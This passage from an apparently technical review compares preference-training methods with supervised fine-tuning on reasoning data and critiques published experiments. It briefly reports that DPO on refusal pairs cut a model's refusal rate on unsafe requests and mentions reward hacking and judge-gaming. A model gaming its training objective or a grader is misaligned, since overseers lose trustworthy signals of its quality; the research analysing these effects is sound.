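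This can happen when long traces differ in only a few tokens. For example, a correct solution of 300 tokens might be paired with a copy that has a wrong number at position 50. The upward and downward pushes on the first 49 tokens cancel, as in the opening of the Natalia traces. After the error, the two traces still share most of their words, but in slightly different contexts. The model represents each context as a vector, called a hidden embedding. The vectors at matching positions are similar, so most of the downward push on a word in the wrong trace also applies to the same word in the correct trace.

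The downward push can also be larger than the upward push. As in SFT, the push on a token's score is proportional to $1-p$. Suppose the word "clips" has a probability of 0.95 after the right number and 0.6 after the wrong one. The upward push is then 0.05 and the downward push 0.40. If 90% of the downward push carries over, the net push on "clips" in the chosen trace is 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, so the word becomes less likely. Small losses add up over a long trace. If 250 shared tokens each lose 0.01 of log-probability and the few tokens that differ gain 1 in total, the chosen trace loses 1.5. The rejected trace usually loses much more, so the margin still grows.

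Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, had suggested that displacement arises when the two responses have a low edit distance, meaning that few changes to the text would turn one into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this on two general instruction-following datasets. They ranked the pairs by similarity, took subsets of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset. Edit distance did not predict which subsets would lose probability. A measure based on hidden embeddings, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, put the subsets in exactly the right order:

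$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Here $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. The score is high when the two sums point the same way and the rejected one is large. Chosen responses in high-scoring subsets became much less probable, while those in low-scoring subsets became more probable. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, because the embeddings of different responses nearly always overlap and a longer response adds more embeddings to its sum. Neither dataset consisted of near-identical mathematical solutions, so edit distance could still matter for pairs made by altering a correct trace.

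The logarithm in the loss adds to the imbalance. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, consider a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. Raising the chosen response to 100% would widen the margin by only 0.92, the same as cutting the rejected response to 4%. Cutting the rejected response to 0.01% would widen it by 6.9. A long chosen trace has more room to rise, since its log-probability may start at −20, but that log-probability can't exceed zero, while the rejected trace's can fall without limit.

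### Where the lost probability goes

Displacement can occur even when each response is a single token. Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a statement. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" became much more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

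A simplified example shows how the opposite answer can become more likely. Words lie on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. The model calculates a word's score by multiplying its position by a number computed from the prompt. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves that number in the direction of the difference between their positions, −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. If the number increases by this amount, the scores change by +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The score for "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises relative to both. The same analysis applies to real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions.

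The effect also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe request and used DPO to favour refusals. In over 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one refusal over another. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. A reasoning dataset that pairs two correct solutions and marks one as preferred for its style could carry a similar risk, although this experiment did not test that.

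Ren and Sutherland found that the probability moves instead to the model's own most likely output, which they call the squeezing effect. To lower the probability of a rejected response, an update reduces its score and raises every other response's score in proportion to that other response's current probability, so the most likely response gains the most. Here is one such update, with a step size of 1.

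| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely response | 80% | 89.3% |
| Another response | 10% | 5.5% |
| Chosen response | 9% | 4.9% |
| Rejected response | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected response started at only 1%, yet the chosen response lost nearly half its probability. If the rejected response and the most likely alternative instead start at 40% each, and the other two at 10%, the same step raises the chosen response from 10% to 10.7%. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this difference to explain why on-policy DPO often works better. A rejected response sampled from the model is more likely to start with a fair amount of probability.

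These calculations cover only the half of a DPO update that pushes down the rejected response. In a single choice among four responses with independent scores, the half that pushes up the chosen response would cancel the change to the other two scores, and the chosen response would become more likely. In long traces, the two halves act on different contexts after the traces split, so they cancel less exactly.

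In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, eight epochs of off-policy DPO lowered the probability of almost every response they tracked, including rephrasings of the chosen one. To see where the probability went, they took the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The log-probability of that sequence rose from −113 to −63. These tokens need not form a good answer, and concentrating probability on them can make a model repeat itself.

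*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same effect. The Llama-3-8B result is evidence against this, because "Yes" was already the most likely token, with a probability of 0.99, so squeezing should have raised its probability. The similarity of the embeddings explains that case better.

The two explanations also lead to different advice about data. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs whose responses are clearly distinct, while Ren and Sutherland's analysis suggests avoiding rejected responses that the model would hardly ever produce. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, likewise attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates from the chosen one. A wrong solution that the model produced by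 a different method could satisfy both conditions.

### Adding an SFT term and other remedies

The best-known remedy in reasoning is to add an SFT term to DPO. Pang and colleagues showed its value in 2024 with Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. In each round, they trained on their pairs of right and wrong solutions with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

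Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen trace, and $\alpha$ was 1. The trained model then became both the starting point and the reference model for the next round. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama-2-70B-Chat. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen traces | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
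| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen traces, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, the SFT term raised accuracy by 11.3 points in the first round. Running SFT beforehand did not give the same benefit. Accuracy reached 81.6% after a fourth round, by which point the gains had nearly run out. Doubling the number of pairs in a single round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds, which suggests that fresh samples from the updated model helped more than extra pairs from the old one.

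The log-probability curves explain only part of the differences in accuracy. Without the SFT term, the chosen traces became less likely on GSM8K, especially when SFT came first. Their likelihood barely rose on both ARC-Challenge and MATH, yet DPO beat SFT on ARC-Challenge and brought no improvement on MATH.

Cho and colleagues warn that the SFT term can dominate. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, they calculate that it pushes the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, which could cause memorisation and pull the model away from the reference. A much smaller $\alpha$ leaves DPO's problem in place. But their calculation uses the total log-probability, whereas Pang and colleagues divide by length. For a 200-token trace, the SFT coefficient is then 0.005 and the DPO coefficient starts at 0.05, so the DPO term is initially stronger. The SFT coefficient becomes larger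 only once the margin exceeds about 29. The SFT term may still have a large effect because it pushes consistently on the tokens that both traces share, where the two halves of the DPO update mostly cancel.

Pal and colleagues proposed another remedy in *Smaug*. Their loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP), adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h_w - \beta h_l - \lambda \max(0, -\beta h_w)\big)$$

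With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, if the chosen log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one falls by 22, the penalised loss is 0.313, compared with 0.127 for DPO. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still lower the loss by making the rejected response even less likely. In this case, a further fall of 10 in the rejected log-probability would offset the whole penalty.

Their own loss, Bounded DPO, removes that option by replacing the rejected response's probability with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. With an equal mixture, pushing the rejected response down can add at most 0.69 to the margin, and any further gain must come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response then keeps at least half its original probability. The proof covers a single pair and assumes the loss falls at every step, but with many pairs, the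 average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

Two other remedies leave the DPO loss unchanged. In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did, though both prevented the drop. Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of a model trained the usual way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Their datasets contained rejected responses that were still reasonable answers, but on mathematics the same method would begin by training the model on wrong solutions.

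### REDI: training on a teacher's mistakes

Pang and colleagues noted that the SFT term might not be necessary with off-policy traces. Xu, Peng and colleagues studied such traces in their work on Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), where a stronger model had written both the correct and the incorrect ones. The first stage is SFT on 77,629 correct traces. The second is one epoch on 53,175 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem, using this loss:

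$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = -\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

The REDI loss has no reference model and no sigmoid. The constant $\alpha$ now sets the weight on the rejected trace. The loss is SFT when $\alpha$ is 0 and treats the two traces symmetrically when $\alpha$ is 1. The researchers settled on 0.8, which makes the loss equal to 0.8 times the symmetric version plus 0.2 times an SFT term. REDI is therefore closer to the remedy of Pang and colleagues than its formula suggests.

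The design came from tests of DPO and SimPO, both of which showed a trade-off between stability and accuracy. The researchers first compared three DPO runs whose initial updates were about the same size. With $\beta = 0.001$, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 80.9% and then collapsed. With $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.1, training stayed stable but accuracy peaked lower, at 80.3% and 78.3%. After a search over learning rates, $\beta = 0.001$ still peaked higher than 0.01, at 82.3% against 81.2%. For SimPO, a larger $\beta$ delayed the collapse and slightly lowered the peak. These results complicate the argument of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, since a stronger restraint made training more stable but somewhat lowered peak accuracy.

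At a high learning rate, the symmetric loss collapsed too, while $\alpha = 0.8$ remained stable. With $\alpha = 0.2$, accuracy stayed near its starting level. The next table compares the main results. The average covers five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in olympiad-level science and mathematics. The last column gives the total reported training time for both stages.

| Model | MATH-500 | Average | GPU-hours |
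|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 epochs | 76.7 | 41.9 | 64 |
| SFT, 5 epochs | 80.4 | 45.8 | 104 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then DPO | 81.3 | 47.2 | 105 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then SimPO | 81.1 | 47.2 | 103 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then symmetric loss | 81.7 | 47.7 | 97 |
| SFT, 3 epochs, then REDI | 81.7 | 48.3 | 97 |
| SFT, 5 epochs, then REDI | 83.1 | 49.5 | 137 |

REDI gained 6.4 points on average over the three-epoch model. Two more epochs of SFT gained 3.9 points in about the same computing time, so the fairer estimate of the benefit from rejected traces is 2.5 points for REDI and 1.4 for DPO. These margins may overstate the benefit, because the researchers tuned settings on MATH-500 and reported the best checkpoint of each contrastive run. The final REDI model slightly outscored DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged 48.6 after training on 800,000 examples.

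The paper includes a proof that REDI training converges, but the proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. For any $\alpha$ above zero, the loss has no minimum because the rejected trace's log-probability has no lower bound. Stability therefore depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

### When a falling likelihood does harm

REDI's best run also steadily lowered the average log-probability of both the chosen and the rejected traces while accuracy rose, and Xu, Peng and colleagues judged the fall benign. This can happen because, at $\alpha = 0.8$, the loss decreases whenever the rejected trace's average log-probability falls more than 1.25 times as much as the chosen trace's.

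A model can solve more problems while giving less probability to a known solution, because accuracy depends on the combined probability of all correct traces, and each problem has very many. For example, "48 ÷ 2 = 24" and "half of 48 is 24" are equally good steps. Training could halve the probability of the wording in the dataset and still raise the total probability of correct solutions from 60% to 75%. Razin and colleagues make a similar point about instruction following, where DPO's good results suggest that displacement is often harmless.

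How much harm this does depends on which responses become more likely instead. The most direct check is to sample new solutions during training and grade them, while also plotting the log-probability of the chosen traces. The speed of the fall is also informative. In the REDI experiments that collapsed, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected traces dropped sharply, the updates suddenly grew larger, and accuracy fell.

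Squeezing can reduce the variety of a model's solutions without lowering its accuracy on a single attempt, if the most likely solution is correct. Xu, Peng and colleagues therefore also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. Applying REDI to the three-epoch model raised this rate from 53.3% to 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, but lowered it from 86.7% to 81.9% on problems from the easier 2023 AMC. On the other three benchmarks, the rate rose by 0.4 to 2.2 points. The model had not generally lost its range of solutions, even though the correct traces in its training data had become less likely.

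## Direct comparisons on the same reasoning data

Few published comparisons of SFT and contrastive training change only whether the model learns from rejected traces, so interpreting their results requires knowing what else differed.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both runs should use the same problems, the same chosen traces and the same starting weights. The problems can easily differ by accident. When both traces in each pair are the model's own samples, the pairs leave out problems that the model always or never solves, so SFT on the full dataset and DPO on the pairs would cover different problems.

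The amount of training also affects the comparison. Contrastive training usually follows an SFT stage, so the final model has trained on the chosen traces twice. If the baseline is the model from the end of the SFT stage, a gain may come from the extra training alone. Researchers can match either the number of updates or the amount of computation. With equal updates, contrastive training still uses more computation, because each update on a pair processes two traces instead of one, and DPO also runs the reference model on both.

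Each method needs its own learning rate, since a rate that suits SFT can make DPO collapse. Researchers should try a similar number of settings for each method and choose the best setting using problems outside the test set. CPO drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term, so comparing the two methods cannot show which change caused a difference in results.

These conditions imply four runs, all starting from the same model after an initial SFT stage.

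| Run | Second stage of training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Measures the total effect of the second stage |
| Continued SFT | SFT on the chosen traces, for as long as the contrastive stage lasts | Measures the effect of extra training on good traces |
| Contrastive loss alone | For example, DPO | Measures the effect of the pairs without an SFT term |
| Contrastive loss with SFT term | For example, CPO | Isolates the rejected traces when compared with continued SFT |

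Continued SFT uses the CPO loss without its contrastive term. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

Continued SFT can considerably change the conclusion of a comparison. In the REDI experiments, it accounted for more than half of the apparent gain. Later sections cover results from work on data from weak models and on Olmo 3, a family of open language models, both of which also include SFT on the chosen responses alone.

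### A large gain on multi-table questions

Singh and colleagues report one of the largest gains from rejected traces. One of their two-table questions requires the total price of products at level 8 that have a certain attribute. Two products have the attribute, but only one is at level 8. The chosen trace includes a level check and ends with 687.59, while the rejected trace omits the check and ends with the sum of both prices, 1,303.81.

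Each of the 1,920 training pairs has a chosen trace from GPT-4o and a rejected one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The questions come from a collection called MMQA. The researchers trained three models and tested them on 355 held-out MMQA questions and three other collections: MMTU (1,793 questions), TableBench (886 questions, each about a single table) and 1,024 questions that they derived from BIRD, a benchmark of real databases. The next table gives average accuracy over the four tests, in per cent.

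| Model | SFT on bare answers | SFT on chosen traces | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0 | 30.5 | 16.8 | 41.3 |
| Mistral-8B | 23.5 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 28.8 | 21.8 | 33.0 |

CPO beat SFT on the chosen traces for every model on every test. Its average lead was between 10 and 11 points for Qwen and Mistral and just over 4 for Llama. DPO, trained on the same pairs as CPO, beat the same SFT baseline in only three of the twelve combinations of model and test.

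The choice of test questions cannot explain the largest differences. On the 355 MMQA questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about 4 points. Qwen's gain from 32% to 50% is more than four times that, but Llama's gain from 38% to 42% could be chance.

The researchers also tested the models on questions that involve three tables, although training had covered only two.

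| Test | Model | SFT on bare answers | SFT on chosen traces | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA | Qwen3-14B | 28.53 | 27.00 | 40.88 |
| MMQA | Mistral-8B | 21.47 | 24.85 | 34.32 |
| MMQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.97 | 28.84 | 35.19 |
| BIRD | Qwen3-14B | 50.00 | 50.00 | 56.25 |
| BIRD | Mistral-8B | 31.25 | 18.75 | 43.75 |
| BIRD | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.25 | 43.75 | 56.25 |

The MMQA results in this table are useful evidence. A score of 28.53% is possible only with more than 300 questions, and CPO leads trace SFT by 6 to 14 points. The BIRD results are much weaker evidence. All nine scores are multiples of 6.25%, or one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 questions. A 32-question test could produce these scores only if all nine models got an even number right. If there were 16 questions, CPO's lead over trace SFT was one question for Qwen, two for Llama and four for Mistral.

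### What else could explain the CPO gain

The CPO runs started from the trace-SFT weights and trained for two more epochs. With 1,920 examples and eight per update, SFT took 2,400 updates and CPO added 480. No run continued SFT for another 480 updates, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the rejected traces from that of the extra training.

Ten epochs is already a lot for 1,920 examples, and two more would probably not add 10 points by themselves. But the CPO stage also changed the training set-up. The learning rate, which had decayed during SFT, returned to its original peak. Both stages used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, but the CPO stage used smaller matrices and applied them only to the attention layers. A fair continued-SFT control would need the same set-up as the CPO stage.

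It is also unclear how much of the CPO loss came from its SFT term. Singh and colleagues give $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO but no value for CPO. The SFT term's share also depends on whether the software summed or averaged that term over tokens, as in the earlier worked example. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a median chosen trace of 60 tokens, averaging would give the SFT term a coefficient of about 0.017, compared with at most 0.05 for the contrastive term early in training.

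The results for smaller training sets are a further reason for caution. Qwen trained with CPO scored 28.2% on MMQA with half of the pairs (960), 31.5% with three quarters (1,440), and 50.0% with all 1,920. At three quarters, CPO did no better than trace SFT on the full set, which scored 32.0%. The last 480 pairs added 18.5 points, after the previous 480 had added 3.3. Learning curves rarely jump like this near the end. One possible explanation is that results vary a great deal between runs, in which case the 50.0% may be partly luck. Repeating the full run with several seeds would test this.

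The scores also depend on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Singh and colleagues checked 57 of its verdicts by hand and describe it as strict, because it rejected eight right answers and accepted only one wrong one. But they also report a precision of 70.37% for the positive class, which would normally mean that 8 of the 27 answers it accepted were wrong. The figures are consistent if 70.37% is actually the recall, the share of right answers that the judge accepted. In that case, the judge rejected about 30% of right answers, and a training method could raise its score by producing answers in a form that the judge recognises more easily.

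DPO's failure here is weak evidence against DPO in general. Qwen's average fell from 30.5% to 16.8% during the DPO stage, ending below that of the model trained on bare answers. A fall that large suggests an unsuitable configuration. The DPO runs reused CPO's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the paper reports no search for a better one. It also doesn't include a run of DPO with an SFT term, which would show whether CPO's advantage comes from that term. Different models wrote the two responses in each pair, so a model could learn to separate GPT-4o's style from Gemini's. A later section discusses this problem.

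### Does DPO fail on structured reasoning?

Singh and colleagues write that they chose CPO partly because earlier work on text-to-SQL, the task of turning questions into SQL database queries, had shown that DPO often fails on structured reasoning tasks. That work, *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), reports nearly the opposite as its main finding, that DPO helped every model once the training data included reasoning traces as well as queries. DPO often failed when the data contained only queries.

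Liu and colleagues trained ten open models of 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on the 9,428 training questions in BIRD. They ran SFT on the correct queries, sampled new queries from each resulting model and executed them on the database, then ran DPO on pairs of right and wrong queries. After DPO, accuracy fell for six of the ten models when they always chose the most probable next token. Tuning the settings, adding an SFT term, switching to KTO and taking pairs from a smaller model all gave gains below 1.5%.

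For the second version, GPT-4o-mini received each question with its correct query and wrote out the steps from the question to the query. The researchers repeated the procedure with these traces, and DPO now improved all ten models. The next table shows accuracy on BIRD's 1,534 development questions for four of them.

| Model | Queries only: SFT | Queries only: DPO | With traces: SFT | With traces: DPO |
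|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-llm-7B | 51.8 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 59.8 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.3 | 63.5 | 63.2 | 65.3 |

DPO's benefit looks larger in this table than the benefit of the whole procedure. For three of the four models, SFT on traces was worse than SFT on bare queries, so part of DPO's gain only recovered that loss. Qwen2.5-14B finished only 1.0 point above its best SFT result. Even without traces, DPO did limited harm. Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy over 16 random samples per question rose from 62.3% to 62.6%, although its accuracy fell when it always chose the most probable token.

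The gains persisted when a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the traces, so trace quality was not decisive. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the format. In their analysis, traces make DPO better at telling right responses from wrong ones and reduce reward hacking, in which a model improves on the training objective without giving better answers. The study has no continued-SFT run, so its results don't show how much of the gain with traces came from extra training on correct ones.

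Because the multi-table pairs contain traces, these findings suggest that DPO should help there. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues sampled both sides of each pair from the model being trained, whereas the multi-table traces came from two other models. The learning rate could also be a cause.

### Corrupted digits and weaker models

Lahlou and colleagues also used off-policy pairs and found that DPO did better than SFT. They trained Falcon2-11B on individual steps from GSM8K solutions, with three epochs of SFT followed by one of DPO. They randomised the digits even in rejected steps from weaker models, since some of those steps might have been valid. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, with 254 in the test set.

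| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| SFT | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| SFT, then DPO with random digits | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| SFT, then DPO with steps from Gemma-2B | 53.68 | 29.92 | 75.94 |
| SFT, then DPO with steps from Llama-7B | 56.10 | 30.71 | 77.05 |

The abstract reports relative increases over the untrained model of up to 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA, or 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. The AQuA figure comes from a separate run that trained on AQuA itself. DPO with random digits scored 3.5 points higher than SFT on GSM8K and 4.3 points higher on AQuA.

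On AQuA, the DPO model answered only 11 more questions correctly than the model trained with three epochs of SFT. Lahlou and colleagues interpret the low SFT score as overfitting to GSM8K. A shorter run supports this interpretation, since the model scored 33.46% on AQuA after one epoch of SFT. The DPO model answered only four more questions correctly than the one-epoch model, so most of the apparent gain came from the choice of baseline.

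The source of the rejected steps affected accuracy more than whether training included a contrastive stage. On GSM8K, rejected steps with random digits raised accuracy above the SFT result, while steps from Gemma lowered it. Using three Gemma steps for each correct one reduced accuracy further, to 51.40%, whereas using three random-digit versions gave 59.29%. The researchers had instead expected almost-correct steps to make the best rejected responses. Random digits may work well because the chosen and rejected steps then differ only in their numbers.

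The tuning favoured DPO, because the researchers chose its learning rate, number of epochs and $\beta$ by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, where they also report the main result. For SFT, they tried one to five epochs on the smaller Falcon-7B and settled on three. This suggests that more epochs would not have helped much, so it partly substitutes for a continued-SFT run, but they did not repeat the check on Falcon2-11B.

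DPO was also more sensitive to details of the data. Adding three worked examples to every training prompt raised the SFT result slightly, to 55.95%, but lowered the DPO result to 50.11%. The baseline in that experiment scored 58.30%, while what appears to be the same recipe scored 58.91% in the main results, so small differences between runs are weak evidence.

In a comparison of losses on the random-digit pairs, DPO scored highest at 58.91%, followed by IPO at 56.40%, ORPO at 55.42% and KTO at 54.59%. The best learning rate the search found for ORPO was 10⁻⁸, 800 times lower than DPO's. A rate that low would leave the model almost unchanged, and ORPO's score is within 0.01 points of the SFT model's. The search therefore found no ORPO setting that improved on SFT, so the comparison doesn't show how a working ORPO run would rank against DPO.

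### Branching from a correct solution

Another way to locate mistakes is to sample them at every step of a solution. In *Reasoning Paths Optimization*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2024) first sampled a correct reference trace for each problem. From each step of that trace, they sampled new continuations until they had one that reached the right answer and one that did not. They dropped the problem if ten attempts did not produce such a pair.

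The loss has two parts. An SFT term raises the probability of the reference trace, and an ORPO-style term compares the two continuations from each step:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(P \mid x) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \sigma(o_i^+ - o_i^-)$$

Here $P$ is the reference trace, $n$ is its number of steps, and $o_i^+$ and $o_i^-$ are the log-odds of the good and bad continuations from step $i$. As in step-level DPO, the shared opening counts as part of the prompt.

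With Mistral-7B, the method beat the best alternative by 3.1 points on GSM8K and by 4.3 points on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. The models labelled "SFT" trained on final answers without any reasoning, so the relevant positive-only baseline is rejection fine-tuning.

The branching method trained on a reference trace plus a correct continuation from every step, while the rejection fine-tuning baseline had no such continuations. A closer control would run SFT on all of these continuations. The methods also trained on different problems, because Chia and colleagues let each one use every problem that met its requirements. Rejection fine-tuning needed one correct trace per problem, DPO and ORPO needed a correct and an incorrect trace, and the branching method needed a correct and an incorrect continuation from every step. The gains therefore support the procedure as a whole,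 but do not isolate the effect of the incorrect continuations.

### Reliability and a matched SFT run

The clearest continued-SFT control is in *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of formal reasoning. The study trained models to translate a problem into logical constraints and submit them to Z3, a program that checks whether all the constraints can hold at once. The model reads Z3's output, corrects its translation if necessary and then answers. For example, it can prove that a conclusion follows by asserting the premises and the conclusion's negation, then using Z3 to confirm that they are inconsistent.

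DeepSeek-v4 Flash generated the training traces. The researchers labelled a trace "gold" if its answer was right and its formal program was substantial, related to the problem and accepted by Z3. Of 14,307 traces, 10,785 qualified. SFT used the gold traces, and DPO then paired them with rejected traces that had failed or had reached the right answer with weak formal support. DPO's learning rate was one sixth of the SFT rate.

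The main evaluation covered 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem. The next table shows the change from SFT to DPO, in per cent.

| Model size | Average accuracy | At least one attempt correct | All four attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 96.0 → 97.0 | 99.5 → 99.8 | 89.2 → 91.7 |
| 9 billion | 97.2 → 97.7 | 99.7 → 99.8 | 92.3 → 93.4 |
| 27 billion | 98.9 → 99.5 | 99.9 → 100.0 | 97.1 → 98.6 |

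DPO seems mainly to improve reliability. It raised the share of problems that the smallest model solved on all four attempts by 2.5 percentage points. But the DPO model solved only 25 problems that the SFT model never solved, and the reverse was true of 8. SFT had already solved almost every problem at least once, which left little room for improvement on this measure.

Ganguly and colleagues then replaced the smallest model's DPO stage with more SFT, using the same amount of computation. They tested the resulting models on 200 problems from each of five harder benchmarks.

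| Training | Average accuracy | At least one attempt correct | All four attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |

Continued SFT matched DPO on reliability, so the rejected traces were not necessary for that gain. DPO still led by 1.2 points in average accuracy and 1.8 points in problems solved at least once, but with 1,000 problems, both leads could be due to chance. Continued SFT may have made the model repeat its usual solutions more consistently while slightly reducing their variety, and DPO may have avoided that reduction.

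The researchers ran the control only on the 4-billion-parameter model. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the first SFT stage lowered the share of problems solved on all four attempts from 97.7% to 97.1%, and DPO then raised it to 98.6%. More SFT might not have matched that result. DPO also reduced the average number of calls to Z3 for all three sizes (from 2.78 to 2.52 in the smallest, for example) and raised the share of answers with sound formal support, but the control results do not cover those measures.

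The results also depend heavily on what the good traces contain. A model trained with SFT on final answers alone solved 12.6% of the harder problems on all four attempts, compared with 40.9% for SFT on full traces. That gap is far larger than the one between SFT and DPO.

### When the chosen response is enough

A study of code completion provides a simple test of what rejected responses add, although its outputs contain no reasoning traces. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) trained models to fill a gap in a source file, given the code before and after it. The chosen response was the developer's own code. The rejected one, from a GPT model, contained something plausible but invented, such as a nonexistent method or variable.

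The study trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with ORPO and DPO on about 100,000 pairs, and ran SFT on the chosen responses alone. ORPO is SFT plus a contrastive term, so comparing it with SFT gives a fairly direct estimate of how much the rejected code helps. The table gives the percentage of completions that exactly matched the developer's code. Delulu is a benchmark of invented identifiers, and HumanEval-Infilling tests general completion in Python.

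| Test | Model size | No training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu | 3 billion | 45.9 | 58.7 | 59.7 | 13.3 |
| Delulu | 7 billion | 42.9 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, single line | 3 billion | 52.4 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 52.4 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, single line | 7 billion | 40.2 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 8.5 |
| HumanEval-Infilling, several lines | 3 billion | 27.1 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
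| HumanEval-Infilling, several lines | 7 billion | 16.1 | 22.9 | 23.7 | 3.4 |

ORPO scored about 1 point higher than SFT on Delulu, but the benchmark has 1,950 problems, so a difference that small could be chance. Training on the rejected code therefore added little or nothing beyond SFT, even on the type of error it was designed to prevent.

Erfanian and colleagues suggest that SFT was sufficient because they selected the data for difficult mistakes. They measured difficulty by how often a rejected completion fooled a panel of language models, but they did not filter the main training set by this score. The SFT half of that set is an ordinary collection of developers' code, balanced by programming language and type of error, so selection for difficulty cannot explain the result.

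Their explanation for DPO's collapse is also incomplete. They argue that DPO models keep writing past the end of the gap. To test this, they cut each completion to the correct number of lines and rescored it. On Delulu, the larger DPO model rose from 24.2% to only 25.8%, still far below SFT at 61.8%, so most of its errors must lie within the completion. The chosen and rejected code often differ by one identifier, which makes likelihood displacement a more likely cause, although they did not report the log-probabilities that would confirm it.

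DPO did not collapse at 3 billion parameters, where it matched SFT on single lines and beat it on longer gaps. On those gaps, SFT had taught the model to write completions that were too short. The records of computing time list only four completed runs for DPO and ORPO together, one for each method at each model size. The researchers therefore had no run with other settings to check whether a lower learning rate or a different $\beta$ would have prevented the collapse.

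### The controls side by side

The next table compares the contrastive result in each study with its closest positive-only baseline. Differences are in percentage points.

| Study | Closest positive-only baseline | Continued SFT of matched length | Contrastive result against that baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | SFT on the same chosen traces | No | CPO: +10.8, +10.5 and +4.2 on average for the three models |
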